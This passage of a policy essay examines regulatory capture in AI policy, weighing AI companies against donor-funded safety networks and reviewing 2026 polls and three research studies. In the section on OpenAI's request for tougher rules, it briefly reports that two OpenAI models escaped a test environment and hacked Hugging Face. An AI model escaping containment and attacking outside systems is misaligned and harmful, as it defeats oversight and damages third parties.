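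The claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for state regulation is weak. R Street counted more than 1,500 AI bills introduced by state legislators in a year. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* reported that Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025. That was nearly triple the previous quarter's spending, but hardly enough to produce so many bills. Gizmodo also noted that OpenAI had called itself "pleased" with SB 53 and that Meta had described the law as a step in the right direction.

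The accusation of a capture strategy is harder to dismiss, and the best test of it is SB 53's exemption for small businesses. In the invented example, Giant gained from Start-up's closure only if the law applied to both. A company that wanted to use SB 53 against start-ups would have fought the exemption, but Anthropic helped to write it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks the word "capture" is wrong because big business created the rules in the first place. In SB 53, the exemption is the provision that big business most clearly helped to create.

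A year earlier Anthropic had also resisted parts of SB 1047, a stricter California bill, and Amodei had warned the state not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". This counts against the view that the company wants rules as heavy as possible.

Exemptions do not fully solve the problem. Ball points out that a threshold based on a model's characteristics covers more and more companies as the frontier advances, until it reaches some that cannot afford to comply. A revenue threshold holds up better over time, since any company that crosses it has income to put toward compliance. It still leaves the Challengers exposed, though perhaps not for long, since Anthropic's revenue rate went from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months.

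Erickson's column suggests that the real target is Meta, whose free models neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can buy up or outspend. But Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so no plausible testing fee would hurt it. A rule could hurt Meta only through what it requires, such as controls that a company cannot maintain once anyone can download the model. Any evidence of a plot against open models is therefore more likely to be in a bill's requirements than in the fixed costs it imposes.

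When Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, Amodei answered that Anthropic tried hard to design proposals that slowed the leading companies and favoured smaller ones. Kahn thought the argument over who benefits was incomplete, because large restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. A cost advantage for large companies is compatible with Carpenter and Moss's weak capture, or with no capture.

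### OpenAI's request for tougher rules

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 fits the strict-rules claim better than Anthropic's does. In July two of its models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. It wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

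OpenAI had just introduced tighter controls, at what it called "great cost". A company that has already paid for a safeguard has good reason to want its rivals to pay too. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra requirements could become a "moat" if they eventually covered more companies, though he also thought more advanced models might need them. A year earlier, while arguing for fewer state rules, OpenAI had itself told California's governor that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not.

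Some of OpenAI's warnings double as advertising. Chris Lehane, its chief lobbyist, said people would need "really superior models" to fend off attacks that used open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But OpenAI has not asked the state to restrict its smallest competitors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules that would cover a few well-resourced laboratories and leave out start-ups and small developers. He also opposed turning safety policy into a policy against open models.

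The AI companies' record gives little support to the idea that they are using safety law to drive start-ups out of business. They may be using it to burden one another or the few companies close behind them, but nobody has measured this.

### Companies that prevent rules or hollow them out

A longer list of company positions supports the opposite claim, that AI companies are the ones capturing regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies use protective technology to keep regulation away. They borrow a distinction between techniques that help a company avoid an existing law and techniques that help it change a coming one. The legal scholar Tim Wu drew this distinction in 2003, when file-sharing services were designing their software around copyright law.

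Synthetic data (artificial data that a computer generates) is one of their examples of avoidance. A company can present it as good for privacy because it describes no real person. The company can also argue that privacy law does not apply because it generated the data rather than collecting it.

Proponents of this view give model evaluations, the tests that companies run for dangerous abilities, as their most important example of companies changing the law. Companies have promised to add safeguards if a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of capability. They call the tests rigorous when defending these voluntary promises, but call the science of testing "nascent" when a legislature proposes to make something compulsory. OpenAI used the word in 2023 when it asked the US government to concentrate on improving the tests, and Amodei used it in 2024 to argue against the prescriptive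 parts of SB 1047. Research grants and partnerships with government institutes then make the testing look more authoritative without making it binding.

Yew and Judge document an argument that benefits the companies whether or not it is true. They do not say that the techniques fail to protect people or that the companies are insincere. The science of evaluation was young in 2024, and a careful legislator might have hesitated for the same reason. Their evidence does not establish the intent that Carpenter and Moss require, but it is a good reason to ask a company which result would persuade it that the science had matured.

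Requests for exemptions are clearer evidence. Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, wanted similar exceptions throughout SB 1047. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) urged California to treat developers as complying with state law if they had signed up to a parallel regime, such as the EU's code of practice or an agreement with the federal testing centre. OpenAI said this would avoid a patchwork of state rules that could slow innovation without improving safety. The Substack critic nomadsvagabonds replied in *The Safe Harbor Trap* that the federal framework meant to replace those rules did not exist.

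*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to study a company that builds a general AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. If the law sets a badly designed minimum safety standard for the adapter, the builder can spend less on safety and rely on the adapter to make up for it, and the final product may be less safe than it would have been with no rule. A builder that persuades legislators to place safety duties on the adapter could get credit for supporting regulation while doing less itself. But better-designed rules in the same analysis can improve safety and leave both companies better off, so a company's support for a rule is poor evidence that the rule is bad.

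Specialists on industry influence lean towards this view. The experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) mainly feared that rules would be missing, weak or lopsided, and Birhane and colleagues found 249 cases fitting patterns of corporate capture in 100 news articles. Spending also supports this view, with technology firms putting more than $100 million into political groups that promote AI.

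The main difficulty for this view is that OpenAI now supports SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill that requires outside audits. The company admits that it has changed its mind about some bills. This could be a more patient way of keeping rules light. OpenAI's strategy, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism", is to back similar laws in enough states that Congress eventually adopts them as the national standard. According to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, he turned to the states because the industry's push for a friendly federal law had stalled. OpenAI endorsed four more California bills in September 2026, after they had passed the legislature.

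Lehane says that common standards need not freeze the rules. The test is what OpenAI does when a state wants stricter rules than the others, or when Congress offers to replace state laws with milder federal rules.

### Allies or counterweight

If strict rules mainly protect large companies, donor-funded advocates of those rules are unwittingly helping the companies. Their sincerity makes matters worse because it makes the rules respectable. Erickson doubts that the help is unwitting, since some of Anthropic's early investors also fund the advocates. If the companies mainly want weak rules, the same advocates are a counterweight to them and are among the few people with the time and staff to argue for binding rules.

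Politico found that the state laws OpenAI favours are generally more permissive than safety advocates want, so on those laws, at least, the advocates and the company were at odds. When OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audits, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was pleasantly surprised, which suggests that Encode and OpenAI had not agreed on the endorsement beforehand.

Advocates can also unintentionally help the companies avoid regulation. Yew and Judge draw their account of voluntary if-then promises from an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later helped lead Open Philanthropy. People in the donor-funded network promoted those promises, and donors have paid for much of the testing behind them. If companies use the promises to delay legislation, the network will have helped weaken the rules it wanted.

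## The view that these networks supply expertise and voice public concern

Few legislators employ anyone who can judge whether a test of a frontier model is any good. Most of the people who can work for AI companies, at salaries that governments don't match. Officials therefore have to bring in outside experts, and defenders of the donor-funded network say the choice is whether those experts come from the companies or from somewhere else.

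### Two outside advisers instead of one

In April 2026, *Debatable*, a feature on the news site Semafor, presented three views on how far the AI industry should influence its own regulation (Chalfant, 2026). Vivek Chilukuri, who runs the technology programme at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought the underlying problem was that governments are so far behind that they often "don't know what questions to ask". Companies know things about new abilities, training methods and the reliability of tests that officials cannot easily learn elsewhere, and rules that ignore this knowledge may fail or do harm. Chilukuri wanted governments to narrow the gap, but he expected that to take time and thought regulation was urgent.

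Chilukuri was talking about companies, not donors, but the argument also supports the network if an official with two outside advisers is harder to mislead than an official with one. Suppose a company tells a legislator's aide that a proposed safety test would take a year. Without a second source, the aide must either accept the estimate or ignore it. A donor-funded researcher who has run similar tests might reply that they took six weeks. Wagner's remedy for information capture, stronger representation for the diffuse public, works in much the same way.

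This argument is good where the two advisers disagree, for example about what a test costs or whether it should be compulsory, but much weaker where they agree. Company experts and donor-funded experts both tend to expect AI to become extraordinarily powerful soon, so an official who hears only from them may never hear from a specialist who would start with bias or privacy.

The other two contributors to Semafor's debate disagreed about the companies' role. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, said officials should collect as much information as possible from companies, but that the companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a group affiliated with a pro-AI political fund, replied that excluding the industry from policymaking would produce ignorant policy.

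Hauser's distinction between informing and writing also helps in judging donors. A funded group that drafts a bill is writing policy, whereas a funded research paper only informs officials. Horizon says its fellowship programme is independent of its funders, but fellowships are harder to classify because a fellow may do both in the same week. Chilukuri himself complained that campaign finance and the revolving door had undermined trust in cooperation between government and industry. Moving more people between donor-funded institutes and government might not restore that trust.

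### Older foundations and outside scientists

American foundations have long paid for this kind of help. The Ford Foundation helped start the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental law group, in 1970. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation has paid for health specialists to work in Congress since 1973. Anyone who regards AI fellowships as capture in themselves should say the same about the health fellowships.

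The comparison is a fair reply to the charge that the donors' methods are new or sinister, but not to Reich, whose objection to large foundations also covers environmental and health donors. AI donors would also find it harder to learn that they were wrong. Doctors can count deaths from smoking, so a health foundation that badly misjudged tobacco would eventually have found out. A donor who overestimates AI risk could go on doing so for decades, because nobody can count catastrophes that have not happened.

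Defenders add that many scientists outside the network share its concern. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer traces the fear that machines might eliminate their makers to Alan Turing in the 1950s, long before any of today's donors. Singer is sympathetic to effective altruism but has often criticised some of its followers for focusing too much on extinction. He still thinks that preventing extremely severe harm from AI, even short of extinction, is no longer a long-term issue.

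The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the first International AI Safety Report, whose 96 expert contributors included a panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, calls it the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy. But he distinguishes synthesis from consensus, and finds that AI policy has no established process for forming consensus comparable to that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, start one.

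So defenders can say that many eminent scientists are worried, but not that scientists have reached a consensus, and experts' estimates of the risk of extinction differ enormously. The network's membership also changes. Bengio's research institute, LawZero, started in 2025 with money from donors including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Bengio had been warning publicly about AI for about two years by then, so the grants cannot explain those warnings, but they make it harder to count him as an outsider.

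### What pollsters asked in 2026

If the public wants stricter rules, the network may be voicing a concern that companies would prefer officials not to hear. American polls partly support this, although the level of concern depends heavily on the question asked.

Politico commissioned the poll that attracted the most attention, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presented a survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) discussed a poll by the online magazine The Argument. The table also includes Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial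 Intelligence* (2026) and a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026).

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | US adults | Pace of AI's advance | 63% too quick, 19% about right, 2% too slow, 16% not sure |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% likely |
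| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | 1,320 people | How much the government has done to regulate AI | 65% too little |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | Risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Pace of AI's development | 64% too fast, about a quarter about right, 8% too slow |
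| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

Politico's well-known figure of 63% includes the 26% who called the risk moderate, and without them it falls to 37%. When The Argument asked whether extinction was likely, 27% said it was, though its poll came before OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment in July, so opinion may have shifted between polls. Quinnipiac got 73% by asking about concern, and people can be somewhat concerned about something they consider improbable. The polls show that at least a large minority takes the danger seriously, but not that most Americans expect a catastrophe.

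Small changes in survey wording can also make the same people sound hopeful or gloomy about AI. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would make the average person's life better, and 35% agreed that it would make it worse. Yet 70% expected harmful unintended outcomes, and 52% expected valuable ones.

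### Whether campaigns created the concern

Polls can partly test David Sacks's claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" is to blame for Americans' distrust of AI. If donors manufactured that distrust, it should have risen as their campaigns grew, and it should be weaker in countries where they campaign less.

The best long series on public concern about AI comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, after donors had been funding work on AI risk for most of a decade. It had jumped to 52% by August 2023, and was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults.

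The jump in concern followed the launch of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so the figures do not show how much of it came from people's experience of the technology and how much from the campaigns. The later figures are more informative, because concern barely moved while Coefficient Giving more than doubled its AI commitments between 2024 and 2025. However, most of that money did not pay for publicity, and a survey question about daily life could miss a growing fear of catastrophe.

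Other polling series do not follow the donors' spending either. Gallup's surveys with Bentley University found that American attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults (Gallup, 2026). The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them, poll finds* (2026) reports that the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own lives rose 11 points in about a year, to 55% in March. The Quinnipiac University Poll put the share at 53% in September, after the summer's incidents and warnings.

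The question about pace gives a similar result. Pew's 63% in February and AP-NORC's 64% in September are almost the same, even though between the two polls the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown and the Trump administration attacked effective altruism for encouraging it. Forlini cited Politico's 63% in reporting that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since those attacks began, but a single poll cannot show growth, and the results from repeated questions suggest there was little.

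Politico also ran its poll in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. According to the Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 55% and 65% of people in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and 45% to 51% favoured a pause. The fear clearly extends beyond Washington's donors and their audience. But the poll took place in the same week as much of the public argument over the company leaders' warnings, and the news had spread abroad.

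General attitudes vary much more between countries, which gives Sacks's claim some support. In a nine-country survey described in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026), 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. The network is strongest in the United States and Britain, but so are the English-language media, which could also explain the difference. The survey also asked about present harm, which is not what most of the donors emphasise. In 34 of 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Local politics, media and advocacy must therefore account for some of the alarm about AI, rather than the technology alone.

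Advocacy groups do ask leading questions. A Future of Life Institute (2025) poll found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would significantly harm humanity "if developed without proper safeguards", a condition that encourages agreement. But pollsters with no stake in the donors' cause also find public concern. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 poll with the free-market Heartland Institute, found 72% of voters concerned. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early 2026, covered by The Washington Times (2026), 57% said AI's benefits did not outweigh its costs, and only Iran was less popular than AI among the subjects tested. These results rule out biased polling as the explanation, but advocacy campaigns may still have created the concern that independent pollsters measured.

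The reasons people give for worrying about AI are harder to attribute to a donor campaign. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting alone, while 33% were more worried about the agents. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch put losing his job to self-driving trucks first, and referred to the film *Terminator* when he talked about machines killing people.

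Most of the public's distrust of AI would probably exist without the donors, though they may have made fear of extinction more respectable and given people arguments for it. The same evidence weakens the claim that the network speaks for the public, since the public ranks several other concerns above the network's main one.

### From general support to a particular rule

Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if development slowed, and 9% did not. In Annenberg's survey, 65% of respondents overall and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. Supporters of almost any AI bill can cite these numbers, even when their bills conflict.

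If the 86% were split evenly among supporters of incident reports, licences and a pause, each proposal would be the first choice of less than 29% of people. Polls show that opinion does split this way. Quinnipiac found that 30% favoured stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. When a December 2025 Fox News poll asked about 1,000 voters who should oversee AI, 28% chose the industry itself, 26% the states and 24% Congress, so whichever of the three a law put in charge, most voters would have preferred someone else.

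Support can also fall once people learn the price. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% with $5 a month added to their energy bill, and to 12% with $50 added. Safety rules also have drawbacks, such as later medicines or a smaller lead over China, which most polls omit or mention vaguely. In Politico's September poll, Trump's voters favoured a pause by 44% to 40%, but nearly half also said the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI, even at some risk.

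Voters might settle such questions at elections if they cared enough about them. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction by AI likely, including 25% who did not put AI among their two most important issues. Only 6% of all voters did put it there. Neither party is an obvious choice on AI, either. According to Labow, 23% trusted the Democrats more on it, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% said neither could do a good job. Legislators therefore have little to fear from voters when they choose between a 15-day and a 30-day reporting deadline, or set the revenue below which companies are exempt.

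The people who do notice are mainly company lobbyists and donor-funded advocates, who have staff to read the bill. Both can truthfully tell the legislator that the public is worried, then propose different deadlines. Political funds can also back candidates of either party. Leading the Future, the pro-AI fund linked to Leamer's group, backed five House Democrats in one week in April 2026.

Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's results with Jain, feared that only a crisis would make AI a leading issue. Officials would then have to act quickly and would turn to specialists, as they did in the cases Haas studied. The specialists available would be those whose positions companies and donors had already funded.

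## How researchers have tested for capture in AI policy

Most accusations of capture in AI policy come from officials, companies and campaigners with a stake in the rules. Three research teams have looked for evidence more systematically, in expert interviews, news reports and public comments. All three looked for capture by industry, and none showed that anyone had captured a particular AI rule, partly because capture is very hard to prove.

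### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss set a test for anyone who claims that capture has occurred. The claimant should:

1. define the public interest, clearly enough that someone could show the definition to be mistaken;
2. show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the special interest;
3. show that the special interest intended this move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

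They admit that such a demanding test may miss real cases, but they think people currently diagnose capture far too often. They compare the usual evidence to a bitter argument between a father and son a few days before the father's murder. Detectives would have good reason to question the son, but the argument alone would not be enough to convict him.

Some of the most famous evidence of regulatory capture is weak. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have long quoted his letter as evidence that the railways captured their regulator, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer expected this to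 happen. They think the strongest American case is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline market until Congress abolished it. Even there, they say, it remains hard to prove that the airlines' own actions caused the harmful policy.

A rule that matches a group's wishes is weak evidence of capture, because the match may have other explanations. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, give several. Officials may be representing the group as they would any other constituents, or may have good reasons to give weight to some feature of its members. The group's interest may also coincide with the public's. If an AI company, a donor-funded institute and a parents' association all ask a state to make developers report dangerous incidents, and the state does so, the law matches all three requests. The match does not show which of them, if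 any, influenced the state, or whether the public lost anything.

Defining the public interest is probably the hardest part of the test. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether to define it by the repeated decisions of democratic majorities or by the calculations of welfare economics. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a more practical benchmark, the intent of the statutes that Congress has passed and the president has signed. An agency that bends a statute to suit an industry has moved away from the public interest by this measure. The benchmark works well for an agency with an established law to enforce, but much of the dispute in AI policy is over what the statutes should say. If donors or companies helped to write a statute, its intent cannot serve as an independent standard for judging their influence.

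### Seventeen interviews with policy experts

For the earliest of the three studies, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Wei and three colleagues then analysed the 17 interviews, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, Britain and the European Union. The team did not contact anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models.

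Wei showed the interviewees a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13 and academic capture in 10. Information management, such as withholding details of how a company trained a model, came up in 9. Only one expert discussed the flood of submissions that Wagner described. These counts are a useful guide to what informed people worry about. But the interviewees were responding to a list, and the 15 mentions of agenda-setting do not mean that it affects policy more than academic capture does.

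Experts described several forms of agenda-setting. Some said companies told officials that regulation would let China win, or published voluntary safety policies that then became the starting point for legislation. A former congressional staffer said companies preferred to argue about technical details, which they know far better than anyone else involved. One British expert described workshops where companies helped officials decide which harms were most important. Critics accuse donor-funded institutes of doing the same thing.

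Wei and colleagues asked experts about the public interest, and the answers show how hard it is to define. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, beneficial use in seven, and no other goal in more than four. Some of the goals conflict, as innovation and harm prevention sometimes do. The researchers did not try to rank the goals, so they could not say which policies would depart from the public interest.

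Most of the interviewees did not think industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, although many were uneasy about how much influence it had. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that capture has already happened. There was little policy to capture at the time, since no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

The interviews are more informative about companies' lobbying tactics. The experts described private meetings, salon dinners and the hiring of former officials as lobbyists. Wei and colleagues also cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. The evidence of intent is weaker because it consists mainly of outsiders' opinions about companies' motives. One policy analyst thought that companies wanted "to maximize their profit", but that some could also fully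 support protecting public safety.

### A hundred news articles

Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, bribery, hyping technology and complaining publicly that rules are unfair. Two researchers read each of 100 news articles and recorded every mechanism they found. After discussing their disagreements, they counted 249 instances.

The team drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection its members had been sharing with each other, and used these to refine the list. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around the international AI summits of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The first period also included the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The team found these reports by filtering more than 24,000 search results for Reuters articles with certain words in the headline. The words included the names of eight companies but no foundation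 or think tank.

The results depended a good deal on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the team's own collection but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. The revolving door appeared in 24% of the team's articles and 5% of the Reuters reports. All 11 articles in which the team found no capture came from Reuters. People who study capture tend to save articles about lobbying, so the Reuters figures are probably a better guide to ordinary news coverage. But even those figures measure only what journalists reported, which may leave out successful private meetings.

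Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. When one article reported a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up, only one reader classed it as economic coercion of a government. The team later limited that category to explicit threats and removed the label from the article. Discussing such cases made the final labels more consistent, but people outside the team might still label the same articles quite differently.

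Many of the 249 instances would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. Among the most common findings was that companies broke or stretched existing laws on privacy, copyright, competition and labour. But a company that infringes copyright has not captured a regulator unless the regulator changes course because of something the company did. Companies can also complain about red tape for years without changing any rules.

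Birhane and colleagues use surveys as evidence of the public interest. In one British survey, 72% of respondents said stronger regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. This is good evidence against having no rules, but it cannot show which version of a rule the public would choose. The team also did not compare successive drafts of any rule, so it could not show that policy had changed.

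Birhane and colleagues write that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs" and that their results do not address cause and effect. Yet they conclude that their findings show "the breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and that policymakers should treat the AI industry's power as an emergency. Their data support the more modest conclusion that companies use many tactics and that the press often reports them.

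### 2,664 public comments

The most recent study tests one kind of capture more directly. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined public comments that American agencies had requested on AI. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets at ten agencies. A docket is the public file an agency opens for a proposed rule or a request for information. After removing duplicates, unreadable files, and comments shorter than two pages (most of them from individuals), the team had 2,664 comments left. An AI model then extracted the citations. In a check against human readers, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations they had marked.

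Comments from businesses contained fewer citations than those from any other kind of organisation, whereas one might expect them to contain the most if companies were overwhelming agencies with technical evidence. A typical business comment of average length had about four citations, while comments of the same length from civil society groups and universities had between nine and ten (2.32 and 2.40 times as many, respectively). Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies did.

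Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, because food companies had done so in public health consultations. But self-citation was common among all types of commenter, and more than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited themselves at least once. Just 38 commenters made 54.8% of all self-citations: 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

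The study's title comes from the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr., who distinguished several roles that experts can play when advising governments. An "issue advocate" tries to narrow the government's choices to a favoured policy, while an "honest broker" tries to widen them by setting out a range of options and evidence. Tran and colleagues describe businesses as issue advocates because businesses cite few sources, mostly websites, and civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of sources.

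The evidence does not fully support describing civil society groups as honest brokers. An advocacy group that recommended licences for AI developers and cited 40 sources, all in favour of licences, would be an issue advocate by Pielke's definition. In this study it would look like an honest broker because its list of sources was long and varied. Tran and colleagues did not record which policies the comments supported or how the writers used their sources. They acknowledge that their measures are only indicators, and that the roles may belong to particular organisations more than to whole sectors.

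The study is also a weaker test of information capture than it first appears. Wagner was worried about volume, and comparing submissions at equal length removes much of the difference between a company that submits 80 pages and a charity that submits five. Companies may also make technical claims from their own experience without citing anything, and officials find these claims the hardest to check. By this measure, universities and civil society groups cited more evidence than businesses did, but the counts alone cannot show whether that reflects an attempt to overwhelm regulators or a public service.

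Tran and colleagues do not define the public interest or measure any change in policy. Many of the dockets have not led to a regulation, so those dockets had no outcome to study. The comments show what organisations did to influence agencies, but not whether it worked. A study by Alexander Love, which they cite, examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. This suggests caution about assuming that the organisations succeeded.

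### The missing study of donors

All three teams were looking for capture by industry, so their results don't show whether donors have captured AI policy. Wei and colleagues say that they examined only corporate influence, and that other special interests may work differently. They interviewed grantmakers at a foundation, but about what companies do, whereas a study of donors would need to examine the grantmakers' own influence. Tran and colleagues put all nonprofits other than universities and trade associations into a single civil society category. That category would include an institute that depends on Coefficient Giving, a group that takes money from Google and a charity that lives on small donations. Donor-funded institutes might account for several of the 13 civil society organisations that cite themselves so heavily, or for none of them.

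The academic work that comes closest to testing for capture by donors is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy wrote in announcing the research that the spread of the AI safety community's members through companies, universities and policy organisations "ensures their continued input" into debates about AI. But the paper does not trace a rule from draft to law to see what that input changed.

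Researchers' own funding may help to explain the gap. Wei was a fellow at the think tank RAND, which paid for the interview study with "gifts from RAND supporters". The paper does not name the supporters, so a reader cannot tell whether any belong to the donor-funded network. Birhane's laboratory at Trinity College Dublin receives grants from the MacArthur Foundation, Luminate, part of the Omidyar Group, and two other funders. These foundations are not the main donors in AI risk, but they too have views about technology policy. Tran works at a university, and universities did well in her team's comparison. None of this is a reason to reject the findings, which the teams describe in enough detail for others to check. But foundations pay for much of the research on corporate capture, and few have an obvious reason to pay for research on capture by foundations. Carpenter warned in ProMarket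 that universities are not neutral judges of capture either, since they increasingly depend on governments and companies for money.

Economists have used grant data to trace influence. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2025) studied American federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2016, using data on companies' gifts to nonprofits. It found that when a company and a nonprofit it had recently funded commented on the same rule, their comments tended to be similar. An earlier version also reported that the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comments when the company's recent grantees had commented too. An official who did not know about the grants might have thought that two independent organisations agreed. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated,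 an amount equal to 35% of federal lobbying spending.

Someone could use the same method to study foundations' influence on AI risk regulation. The researcher would collect every draft of a set of AI bills and rules, record who proposed each provision and when, and match the proposers to their funders. The data should also include companies, because a donor and a company may both support the same provision. Many of the grants are already public, as Weiss-Blatt's totals show. But a link between grants and provisions would be far from proof of capture.

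One difficulty is that the public interest depends on how likely a catastrophe is. A researcher could avoid choosing a single probability by calculating how high it would have to be for a rule to be worthwhile. Suppose a rule costs society $20 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. If that chance was 2% to begin with, the rule would prevent an average of $20 billion of damage a year, which equals its cost. The researcher could then report that the rule serves the public if the yearly risk is above 2%, and readers could apply their own estimates. This would not settle the argument about risk, but it would identify any rules that are too strict on almost anyone's estimate, and those would be the best places to look for capture by donors. The same calculation could identify rules that are too weak even on a low estimate, which would be the best places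 to look for capture by companies.

It is harder to show that donors influenced policy than that companies did, because donors choose people who already agree with them. A researcher who calls for licences after receiving a grant might have called for them anyway. The best evidence would come from cases where luck decided who got the money. Researchers could compare congressional offices that asked for a donor-funded fellow and received one with offices that asked and did not. They could also study the collapse of FTX in November 2022, when its Future Fund stopped paying grantees for reasons unrelated to their opinions. If the groups that lost funding fell silent, and the provisions they favoured then disappeared from later drafts, this would be good evidence that the money had mattered, though not perfect evidence, because the scandal also damaged effective altruism's reputation.

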